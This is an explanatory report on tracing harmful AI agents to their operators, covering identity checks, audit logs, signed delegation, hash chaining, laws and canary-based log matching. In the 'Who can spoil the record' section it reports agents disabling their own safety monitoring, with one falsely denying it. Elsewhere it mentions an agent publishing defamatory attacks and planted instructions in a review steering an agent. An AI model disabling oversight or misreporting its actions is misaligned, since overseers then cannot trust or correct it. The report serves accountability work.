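### How a know-your-customer check works

Suppose the travel company applies for an account with a model vendor that is as strict as a bank. The procedure has six steps:

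1. The vendor collects the company's legal name, address and registration number, and the name of the employee who is applying.
2. It verifies these details by comparing them with the official company register and the employee's face with a passport.
3. It screens the names against sanctions lists and its own list of banned customers.
4. It monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit the customer, such as a travel company that starts writing malware.
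5. It retains the documents for a fixed period, usually including some years after the account closes.
6. It discloses them when a court or another authority makes a lawful demand.

If any step fails, an investigator may end up with nothing. Jared Der-Yeghiayan traced a website to Mark Karpeles's server, but whoever registered the site had given a false name, address and phone number, and evidently nobody had checked them. Keeping records matters because harm can surface late. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records, and by then a less conspicuous operator could have closed an account and left.

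Even a perfect check establishes only who opened the account, not who was using it on the night of the emails.

### Where to put the check

Lawmakers could impose this duty at several points between an operator and a victim.

| Who checks | What they would know | Whom they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The account holder, and what the model read and wrote | Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, and users like Mina who are customers of the operator |
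| Cloud provider | Who rented the computers that the agent ran on, and when | Operators who use their own computers, and customers of a reseller |
| Payment firm | The payer's verified name, and how much went to which vendor | Operators who pay nobody, and anyone whose employer or client pays |
| Agent registry | Which person or company registered an agent | Everyone who does not register |
| Service the agent visits | What the agent did there, and through which account | Agents that work through a customer's ordinary login |

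Payment firms are the only ones on this list that already have a duty to check identity almost everywhere. He and colleagues point out that remote financial services operate under identity rules in every major jurisdiction. But the travel company's bank would see only a monthly charge from a model vendor, which would look the same whether the agent booked flights or threatened hotels.

The model vendor is probably the best single party to check an operator's identity, because it holds both the customer's details and a log of the text that the customer's agents produced. The unknown operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used models from several vendors, and a thorough check by any one of them would have recorded the operator's name. Shambaugh would still have had to find out which vendor to ask and then persuade a court to order disclosure.

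To reach Mina, a rule would also have to make the travel company check its customers' identities, or at least record which customer gave the agent each task.

### What model vendors check now

As of December 2026, the big model vendors' identity checks are largely company policy, and most apply only to some customers. OpenAI's minimum is a phone number. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a developer must verify one to create a first API key, the code that lets software call OpenAI's models. Later keys and new ChatGPT accounts don't require phone verification.

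OpenAI asks for more proof of identity before it gives access to certain products and models. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to provide its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare these with government records and screen the business for risk. Individuals show a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. The limit was looser when the scheme began in April 2025. Singh reported in Business Standard that an ID could then verify one organisation every 90 days.

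Customers who fail or never take the check keep their existing access. So a person can presumably still run an agent on one of OpenAI's less restricted models after giving little more than a phone number and a means of payment.

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities and routine platform integrity checks. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not store copies. It promises to disclose the data to outsiders only in response to valid legal process.

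Both companies appear to concentrate identity checks on riskier uses, which sensibly limits the burden. But an agent doesn't need a restricted capability to cause the harms in Shambaugh's case or the hotel example, because almost any current model can write a defamatory blog post or 300 rude emails.

### The US proposal for cloud providers

The US government came close to requiring companies that rent out computers to check their customers' identities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule in January 2024, following an executive order of January 2021. The rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was aimed at foreigners who use American cloud services for cyberattacks.

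Under the proposal, each US cloud provider would have had to write and maintain a Customer Identification Program, a know-your-customer procedure adapted to its risks. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the proposal also covered resellers and would have required reports when foreign customers trained powerful AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

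A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the proposal as not enacted, and no final rule appears to have followed. The rule would have helped identify foreign operators who rented American computers. It would not have required providers to identify American customers, although providers would have needed some way to tell which customers were foreign.

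A different BIS rule did take effect, on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on shipping advanced chips by using the chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

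Data centres will therefore have to learn more about who owns their customers. But the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a single agent needs a tiny fraction of that. The rule also depends on where a company is based, so a data centre could comply without learning which person at the company runs an agent.

### Know Your Agent

"Know Your Agent" is a name for several products and proposals, and no general law stands behind it. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, looks at the problem from the side of the service that an agent visits. When an agent asks to do something, the service would make three checks:

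1. It checks the digital signature of the agent's operator, and turns the agent away if there is none.
2. It checks whether the person behind the agent gave permission for this exact action, and whether that permission has expired.
3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap, and asks the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three succeed, the service acts and sends the person a receipt. Loosemore sees early payment schemes as a hint of how this could work. In these schemes, the user signs an instruction, the agent can spend only within tight limits, and the transaction leaves a record. But Loosemore does not know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing.

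Many agents, however, carry no signature. Some work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the service receives the same login and device information as it would if the user were typing. Loosemore proposes keeping the caps and confirmations for everyone. This would limit the damage an unidentified agent can do, but it wouldn't give an investigator any name beyond the one on the account.

Companies such as Okta and Ping Identity also sell identity systems that register each agent and tie it to a verified human or organisation, according to He and colleagues. These systems should help a company that has lost track of which employee started which agent, but someone who plans to harass strangers has no reason to buy one. Even the US government was at an early stage in August 2026, when Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said it had no unified identity system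 for agents across its agencies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Cossa's office planned to start pilots that autumn.

Researchers are also designing systems without a central registry. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity that combines a cryptographic key, fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, and a time-limited grant of authority from a human. The fingerprints are meant to guard against an operator who registers an agent honestly and later replaces its model with a malicious one. Such a replacement would be less of a problem for attribution, because the key would still lead to the same human.

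That proposal and the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe both use credential formats standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, the main standards body for the web. The formats let a service check who issued a credential and whether anyone has altered it, but not how carefully the issuer examined a passport.

### How China's system separates the name from the agent

Most of these schemes identify the operator to at least one business. The Chinese system would let a court find the operator while hiding the operator's name from every business involved. Under this method, which He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, two government bodies each hold half of the information.

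Suppose a woman in Shanghai wants to run an agent that books appointments. Registration and use would go as follows:

1. She opens an application run by the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. It redirects her to an identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry.
2. The ministry verifies her identity, including a check of her face. It tells SIC that she is a real person and sends a reference number, but not her name. The number stays the same whenever she deals with SIC, and any other organisation would receive a different one.
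3. SIC gives her a digital identifier. She installs SIC's software and registers her agent's public key, and SIC issues a credential that connects the key to her identifier. She can add more agents later without another face check.
4. When the agent contacts a clinic that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The clinic learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who, and keeps the proof as a record.

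If the agent then defrauds the clinic, a legal authority has to combine SIC's records with the ministry's to find out who runs the agent. The authority takes the agent's identifier from the clinic's record and compels SIC to hand over the matching reference number. It then compels the ministry to disclose the name that matches that number.

| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Her name and the reference number |
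| State Information Center | The reference number and her agents |
| The clinic | The agent's identifier and a record of its calls |
| Legal authority | All of it, after separate demands to SIC and the ministry |

Companies that run agents go through a similar process, but a body that manages company registration data verifies them instead of the police ministry.

The separation protects against businesses and thieves. The clinic has no name to sell or leak, and someone who stole SIC's entire database would not get the names of the people who run the agents. Protection against the state is much weaker. Both bodies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and policy, not a technical barrier, would stop an authority from making improper demands to both. The system does not notify the person traced. Each body can log its own part of a trace, but no overseer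 can currently combine the logs to see how often the state unmasks people.

A stronger, cryptographic version divides the power to reveal a name among several parties, so that, say, at least three of five must cooperate. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but it would have required rebuilding the national identity service that their system relies on. The EU's planned digital identity wallet instead lets users decide what to reveal. That protects them from the state as well, but a user who has caused harm can choose to reveal nothing.

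The biggest limitation for attribution is that registration is voluntary. An operator needs the credential only for services that require it, so the system's reach depends on how many do. The system also cannot distinguish a main agent from the helper agents that share its key. Even with a complete record of the agent's visits, a victim cannot find out who is responsible without the authorities' help. The system would have done little to help Shambaugh unless GitHub had required a credential and the authorities had agreed to act on his complaint.

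He and his colleagues wrote their paper in July 2026, when the system was running only in internal tests and a public launch was due by the end of September, so the paper contains no figures from public use. They include the system's architect and staff of the bodies that run it, so their account of how the parts fit together is probably reliable, and they are frank about its weaknesses. Their arguments about when such a system is justified are analysis, as is their prediction that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them. Nothing published so far shows whether officials would refuse an improper demand.

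### What happened when researchers asked for untraceable companies

Shell companies provide good evidence of how identity rules work when private firms have to apply them. A shell company has no real business of its own but can hold a bank account or own a house. International standards require that authorities be able to find its real owner. In practice, this depends largely on the firms that set up and sell shell companies, because they deal with the customer.

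In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested those firms by posing as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if the firm required a certified copy of a government photo ID.

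About 48% of the firms' replies fell short of that standard, and in 22% the firm required no identification. One firm wrote that all it needed was "the name you want for your new company".

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. The suspicious customer claimed to advise on government contracts in a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. Outside the US sample, 8.7% of the baseline emails and 8.9% of the suspicious ones produced an offer with no ID required. Fewer firms replied to the suspicious customer, but those that did were no stricter. Reminding firms of the rules, or of the penalties for breaking them, did not make them more likely to comply.

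When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the share of emails that led to a demand for certified ID fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, but the share that led to an offer with no ID at all also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. The promise of extra money made some firms less strict but did not make a fully anonymous company easier to get.

Firms in tax havens were much less likely to make anonymous offers than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A customer would have had to contact more than 25 firms in tax havens to get one such offer, compared with about ten in OECD countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found OECD firms less compliant, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. In the original experiment's main US sample, only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents.

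*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a second round from 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 comparable emails. Many countries had tightened their laws between the two rounds.

| Outcome of an email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker ID accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
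| No ID required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The small rise in the last row may mean nothing, because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed. But there is no sign of improvement. A criminal needs only one anonymous offer, and if each email has an independent 10% chance of getting one, somebody who sends 20 has an 88% chance of succeeding.

One possible explanation is the kind of rule that governments chose. Several required owners to name themselves in public registers, but nobody verified the entries. The British register, for example, included an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven".

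The same could happen with AI agents if governments ordered vendors to check identities but didn't monitor whether they did. A lax vendor gains customers, while other people suffer the harm. However, the original experiment also found that company sellers almost always asked for ID in several countries that regulated them. *Global Shell Games* argues for licensing and auditing these firms and penalizing those that fail. This should be easier with model vendors because there are far fewer of them. A regulator could also repeat the experiment on model vendors by applying for accounts under invented names, then publish the results.

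The experiments measured only whether firms asked for documents, not whether they would notice a forged passport, so the true rate of anonymous companies could be higher than these figures.

### The objections to identity checks

In comments on the US cloud proposal, CDT (2024), a digital rights group, argued that the rule would have made providers give customers' information and transaction records to the Commerce Department without the subpoena, court order or warrant that US law requires. Lawmakers could fix this by leaving the records with the company and requiring a legal order for each disclosure. Anthropic promises its users roughly this, but a statute would be stronger because a company can change its policy.

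Some people need anonymity for lawful reasons. A nurse might use an agent to collect evidence of unsafe practices at a hospital, and someone who has fled a violent partner might not want any company to hold their new address. Small businesses also have good reason not to reveal themselves to every platform their agents visit, according to He et al. A pseudonym that only a court can lift would help in all these cases, as long as the courts are independent. If the person fears the state, such a pseudonym could make matters worse by giving the state a list to work from. He et al. accept this and conclude that such a system should not exist where courts cannot restrain the authority that does the tracing.

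Collecting passport images also creates a risk of theft. CDT warned that the cloud proposal could turn providers into attractive targets, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported similar worries among Claude's users. Vendors can reduce the risk by having a specialist hold the documents, as Anthropic does. But if many vendors choose the same specialist, one break-in could expose all their customers. Splitting the data between two organisations is safer. Deleting the images after a successful check and keeping only the name and the result is also safer, but investigators could not then re-examine a document they suspected was forged.

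The objection about cost is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* concluded that checking identity mainly when a customer signs up would be expensive and do comparatively little to reduce risk, and recommended managing risk over the whole life of an account. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's aim but predicted that its methods would be ineffective. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University disagreed in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, calling customer identification an important step despite its limitations.

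Watching an account may do more to stop an attack than checking the user's identity at the start, but it can't supply a name for attribution if nobody collected one.

Identity checks would burden small developers most. A large company has lawyers and a registration number, while a student with a weekend project may have neither, and may come from a country whose documents the vendor doesn't accept. Mistaken rejections can also be hard to reverse. OpenAI does not let its staff override a failed verification and gives no details about individual decisions, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic offers several attempts and a form for reaching its staff. Lawmakers could spare most small developers by requiring full checks only above a certain level of spending or for riskier capabilities. Shambaugh's attacker would probably have stayed below any such threshold, since running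 one agent for a few days costs very little.

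## Keeping records of what an agent did and on whose authority

A verified name shows who opened an account, but not what an agent did with it or who told it to. In the hotel example, the evidence of who was at fault was mostly instructions, settings and complaints. An audit trail can preserve much of that evidence before anyone knows it will matter.

### What an audit trail must hold

To support attribution, each entry needs nine pieces of information.

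| Field | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Time | The order of events, and which entries to compare in other companies' logs |
| Agent instance | Which of the operator's many running copies acted |
| Account | Which customer the operator should look up |
| Model version | Whether other agents on the same version behave in the same way |
| Instruction | What the user and the operator asked for |
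| Permission used | Whether anyone had allowed the action |
| Tool call | What the agent tried to do, such as send an email |
| Result | Whether it succeeded |
| Delegating party | Who passed the task to this agent |

The instruction field has to include what the agent read as well as what its user typed. If a rival hotel had planted an instruction in a review, and the log held only Mina's request for a refund, the agent would seem to have made threats on its own.

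Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, divide this information among four types of record:

- Interaction records hold what people asked for, approved or refused, and how the model replied.
- Action records hold what the agent did to an outside system, such as adding an event to a calendar.
- Delegation records hold who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and within what limits.
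- Authorization transition records hold changes in permission, such as a user's approval of a new kind of access.

By reading the transition records in chronological order, an auditor can work out which permissions an agent had at any moment, even if they changed during a task. For example, if a user withdraws permission to send emails at 01:55 and the agent sends one at 02:00, a log that contains only the original permission makes the email look authorised.

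The paper's sample action record, which is presented only as an illustration, has no field for the model version or the result. It also lists the person behind the agent as "user-123", which helps with attribution only if somebody has checked who that user is.

### A ticket bought by a sub-agent

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which of the three was at fault.

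The same thing could happen to Mina. Suppose she asks the travel company's agent for a refundable economy ticket costing at most €200. The agent passes the task to a sub-agent, meaning an agent that another agent puts to work, which belongs to a booking agency. The sub-agent buys a non-refundable business-class ticket for €900. If everyone keeps records, they look like this:

| Time | Step | Who keeps the record | What it contains |
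|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Mina instructs the travel company's agent | Travel company | Refundable economy ticket, at most €200 |
| 10:01 | The travel company's agent instructs the sub-agent | Travel company | Any ticket, at most €2,000, permission ends at 10:30 |
| 10:04 | The sub-agent orders the ticket | Booking agency | Non-refundable business class, €900, within a €2,000 limit |
| 10:04 | The airline accepts the order | Airline | The same order, the agency's account and the payment |

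The records also share a number, called a trace identifier, and each record points to the record of the step before it, so an auditor can follow the purchase back from the airline to Mina. The mistake happened at 10:01, when the travel company's agent added a zero to the limit and left out the word "refundable".

Suppose the travel company kept no record of the 10:01 instruction. Its agent may have passed on the wrong limit, which would make the travel company responsible for Mina's loss, or the sub-agent may have ignored the right limit, which would make the booking agency responsible. The agency has a record of a €2,000 limit, but it wrote that record itself and benefits from the higher figure.

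A gap at the booking agency would be worse for an outside victim, who has to start at the last step and work backwards. If the ticket had been bought with a stolen card, the airline's record would lead the police to the agency's account. Without the agency's record, the police could not tell which of its customers had sent the order, so the travel company's records, though complete, would not help.

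### Signing each permission

The two companies could settle their argument about the €2,000 if each party signed a statement of what it allowed the next one to do. This is called signed delegation. It uses private and public keys, as Dread Pirate Roberts did to authenticate his posts. For Mina's ticket, it would work as follows:

1. Mina approves the booking, and her app signs a permission for the travel company's agent to buy one refundable economy ticket for at most €200 before 11:00.
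2. The travel company's agent signs a permission for the sub-agent to buy the same ticket, with the same limit, before 10:30. It attaches Mina's permission.
3. The sub-agent signs its order and sends it to the airline with both permissions.
4. The airline checks each signature against the signer's public key. It also checks that neither permission has expired and that the second allows nothing the first did not.
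5. The airline accepts or refuses the order and keeps the whole set of documents.

If the travel company's agent had signed a permission for €2,000, the airline would have seen that Mina had allowed only €200. Even if the airline had skipped the check, the booking agency could have shown the travel company's signature afterwards.

Software already uses digital tokens to prove what it is allowed to do, but most tokens don't support the fourth step. The IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that tokens usually list a fixed set of permissions. Often only the company that issued the token enforces the rule that later parties can't have more permissions than earlier ones, so an outsider like the airline can't check whether the rule was followed.

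The chain also depends on every party using it. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on a proposal for shared audit standards, asked for guidance on cases where one step relies on cookies or an ordinary login session. If the sub-agent logged in to the airline's website with Mina's password, the airline would receive no signed permission and would see only a customer buying a ticket. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence of who controls an account, not as proof that a person took the action.

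Ramil and colleagues see signed, time-limited delegation as a defence against owners who deny responsibility for their agents. It makes a denial much less believable. But as in the Silk Road case, a signature identifies only the key, not the person using it, so an owner can still claim that somebody stole the key.

### Chaining the entries together

Signatures protect individual permissions, but the travel company could still rewrite the rest of its log after Mina complained. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. It uses digests, the short codes, also called hashes, that Thomas Kiernan compared when he examined Ulbricht's USB drive. Changing even one character of a text changes its digest, and if the method of computing digests is sound, finding a different text with the same digest is impractical.

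1. The system writes the first entry and calculates its digest.
2. It includes that digest in the second entry, then calculates the digest of the whole second entry.
3. It does the same for every later entry.
4. An auditor recalculates the digests in order. If someone has changed an entry, its digest no longer matches the copy in the next one.

In symbols, dₙ = H(eₙ, dₙ₋₁), where eₙ is the content of entry n, dₙ is its digest and H is the function that calculates digests. Each digest depends on the one before, so the newest depends on every entry in the log.

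Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone changes €2,000 to €200 in entry 400. Entry 401 still contains the digest of the original entry 400, which no longer matches, so the change is obvious. To hide it, the forger must recalculate 601 digests, from entry 400 to entry 1,000, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A chain therefore gives little protection against a company that holds the only copy of its log.

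The company can fix this by regularly sending its newest digest to somebody it doesn't control. If an outside body received the digest of entry 1,000 on Monday, the company could not replace any of the first 1,000 entries on Tuesday without producing a different digest. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a "transparency log", a register that accepts new records but never changes old ones. It issues a receipt for each record, after which nobody can deny that the record existed or what it contained. Bitcoin's blockchain has similar protection, since it also chains digests and many computers hold copies.

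Neither signatures nor hash chains prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the sub-agent wrongly reports that it bought a refundable ticket, and the agency's system stores that report, the false entry will still have a valid digest.

They also can't prove that the log is complete. Hash chaining shows when someone has removed an entry from the middle of a log, but if the sub-agent bought a second ticket and never recorded it, the chain would have no break. An auditor would have to compare the log with someone else's records, such as the airline's, which would show both tickets. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on this kind of comparison. They concede that it fails if the outside service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes.

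### Who can spoil the record

The agent itself can also interfere with the records. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

An agent's own account of its actions is therefore weak evidence, even when the agent has no human accomplice. Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that the agent is not trustworthy, so in their design the service that receives a request records what it received, not what the agent reports having sent. The operator should also deny the agent permission to edit the log or turn it off.

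The operator has an even stronger motive to interfere, because the log may be the main evidence against it. An independent company could keep the log instead. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a cheaper arrangement, in which each operator stores its own agents' records and exchanges copies with the operators it deals with. They note that this requires more trust in each operator.

Employees can also alter records for their own reasons. Carl Force and Shaun Bridges both had access to a Silk Road administrator's account and had thefts to hide. A company can reduce this risk by preventing the people who run its agents from changing the logs.

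Kühlewind and Birkholz offer attestation as an optional remedy for altered software. An attestation is a signed statement of which program was running, and with which settings, when it made a record. This would help an auditor notice that someone had replaced the logging program, but not that the model had sent it false information.

The receipts that Loosemore recommends for users would help too. If the airline had sent one straight to Mina, she would have her own copy of the order, which neither the airline nor the booking agency could change later.

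### The work on a common standard

An auditor could follow Mina's ticket only because three companies used the same trace identifier and recorded permissions in compatible ways. No common standard requires this yet. According to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), existing systems log separate aspects of what happened but have no shared way to connect a user's intention with the permissions and actions that followed.

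That document was a request for a session at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026 but included a session on the subject in its San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, a preliminary discussion that can come before the IETF forms a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover.

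Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is a working document with no formal standing, and it expires in March 2027 unless they update it. IETF standards often take years to finish, so lawmakers who want compatible records soon would have to specify a format themselves or accept whatever the large vendors adopt.

A common standard would also have to specify what an identifier refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of this at the San Francisco meeting and notes that standards developers have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If an airline recorded only the identity of the booking agency's software, an investigator could not tell which of a thousand copies had bought Mina's ticket.

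### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require logs, but the duty has not started and won't cover most agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Organisations that use high-risk systems have a similar six-month duty.

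In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the start dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

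Whether an agent needs logs therefore depends on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally need them, but the travel company's refund agent and MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would not.

Where the duty does apply, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The duty was not designed for attribution, and the general rule does not specifically require logs to name whoever gave an instruction. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified the results, according to datenschutz-notizen.

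Two American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation.

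These deadlines are much shorter than the 29 days or more OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after finding it. But California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so a similar breach would probably fall outside it. Developers also report to the state, not to the victim. Neither law would require the travel company to report 300 threatening emails, because the company only uses a model that somebody else developed.

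### How long to keep the records

Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough in the Medicare case, because OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach, which would have left about three months to ask for them. Six months would have been far too short for the evidence that identified the dark-web operators. Ulbricht's job advertisement was about twenty months old when Gary Alford found it, and AlphaBay's welcome emails were two years old.

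Keeping records longer increases the risk to privacy, because an agent's records can reveal more than a browsing history does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Their instruction to the agent contains all of these details, which a list of airline websites would not reveal.

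Signed permissions can reveal private information too. The airline in Mina's case would learn that she was willing to pay €200 and could raise a €150 fare accordingly. A trace identifier that helps an auditor follow one purchase could also help companies combine what they know about her.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections. A company could register only the digest of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere, although the registration would still reveal that a conversation had taken place. It could use a different identifier with each service. It could also replace the earlier part of a delegation chain with a code that only it can decode. The airline would then see the code instead of Mina's name, but investigators would have to ask the company that issued the code for her name, and could not get it if that company had closed or deleted the key.

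A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. Operators could keep times, accounts, permissions, delegating parties and digests for several years, releasing them only under a court order. They could delete the text of instructions and replies after six months unless someone had complained. If Mina had saved her own copy of an instruction, she could still use the digest to prove it was genuine. The operator would need to add random data before calculating the digest, because otherwise someone could work out a short instruction by trying likely ones until one produced the same digest.

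This would protect users' privacy but leave victims who complain late with less evidence. If the hotel manager complained after a year, she could still learn that the travel company's agent had been working for Mina. But unless somebody had saved the text, she probably couldn't learn whether Mina had asked for the threats or a rival had planted them.

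## Matching an outside incident to a vendor's logs

Even a complete log doesn't help the hotel manager until someone finds the right session, meaning the right run of exchanges between an agent and a model. Chocron and colleagues propose putting a canary where the agent will read it. If the agent passes what it reads to a hosted model, the canary enters the vendor's log, and the vendor can search for it to find the account.

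### How a request would work

Under this protocol, victims could not send requests to vendors themselves. An authority would do so for them, such as a police force or a company that the vendor has registered in advance. In the hotel example, the police could proceed as follows:

1. They read the manager's report and judge whether the operator is likely to be hiding.
2. They write a reply to the agent that contains one or more canaries, send it from the manager's address and note the time.
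3. They ask each participating vendor to search the sessions that were active around that time.
4. Each vendor ranks the sessions that match and passes a short list to its own staff for review.
5. The vendor either deals with the account itself, for instance by warning the travel company, or gives the account details to the police if the law allows.

The manager can answer the agent's emails. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't take messages, so the authority has to predict where it will go next and leave canaries there. If the agent is working through a company's staff one by one, the authority could prepare the next few mailboxes. It could also plant a file that records when the agent opens it. An emailed reply gives a less exact time, because the agent may not check its inbox for hours, and a longer window contains more sessions.

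Chocron and colleagues note that a passage the agent has already read can serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique within the window, so the authority may not need to plant one. An angry reply that the manager sent on the first night might work if the vendor still had the log.

### Canaries of exact text

The simplest canary is a piece of text that the vendor searches for exactly, such as a random code, a filename or a case number. When the agent passed its messages to the model unchanged, Chocron and colleagues recovered almost all such canaries, with almost no false matches. A code of 12 random hexadecimal digits has about 281 trillion possible values, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain it by chance.

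One such code should be enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues expect most harm from agents in the near term to be unintentional, so one code may be enough in most cases, including most versions of the hotel example.

However, an exact match shows only that a session read the canary, and that session may not have done the harm. If the manager uses an AI email assistant from the same vendor, her account could match. If Scott Shambaugh had put a canary in a public discussion on GitHub, any agent that visited the page could have picked it up. Sending the canary in a private message avoids much of this problem, and the vendor can also check what each matching session wrote.

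US investigators have already used the text of ChatGPT conversations to find an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. In a child-exploitation case, an undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the unidentified administrator of several dark-web sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The warrant covered whichever account contained one specific prompt and two specific, lengthy responses, which Pfefferkorn thinks made a false match highly unlikely. OpenAI apparently complied. The text served the same purpose as a canary, although nobody had planted it.

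### Canaries of meaning

An exact-text canary can be lost if the operator's software rewrites messages before the model reads them. For operators who may be doing this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are patterns of style, topic or structure. A reply might keep one analogy going throughout, insert Latin phrases or give the time of every event to the minute. A rewrite can change the words and still leave the pattern. However, the vendor can't find the pattern with a text search and needs a trained classifier.

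Canaries of either kind are harder to remove if the agent needs them for its task. A refund agent can't do much without a booking number, so a booking number makes a good canary.

Patterns of meaning also turn up in innocent conversations, since some people really do use Latin phrases. The authority therefore picks several at random from a larger list, and the vendor counts a session as a match only if it finds enough of them. In the notation of Chocron and colleagues, the authority plants k canaries and the vendor must find at least m. If each pattern appears independently with probability p, then:

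P(match) = the sum, for i from m to k, of C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i patterns out of k. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the vendor's classifier detects each pattern in 90% of the sessions that contain the canaries and in 10% of unrelated ones. With five canaries, the results would be:

| Canaries the vendor must find | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
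|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

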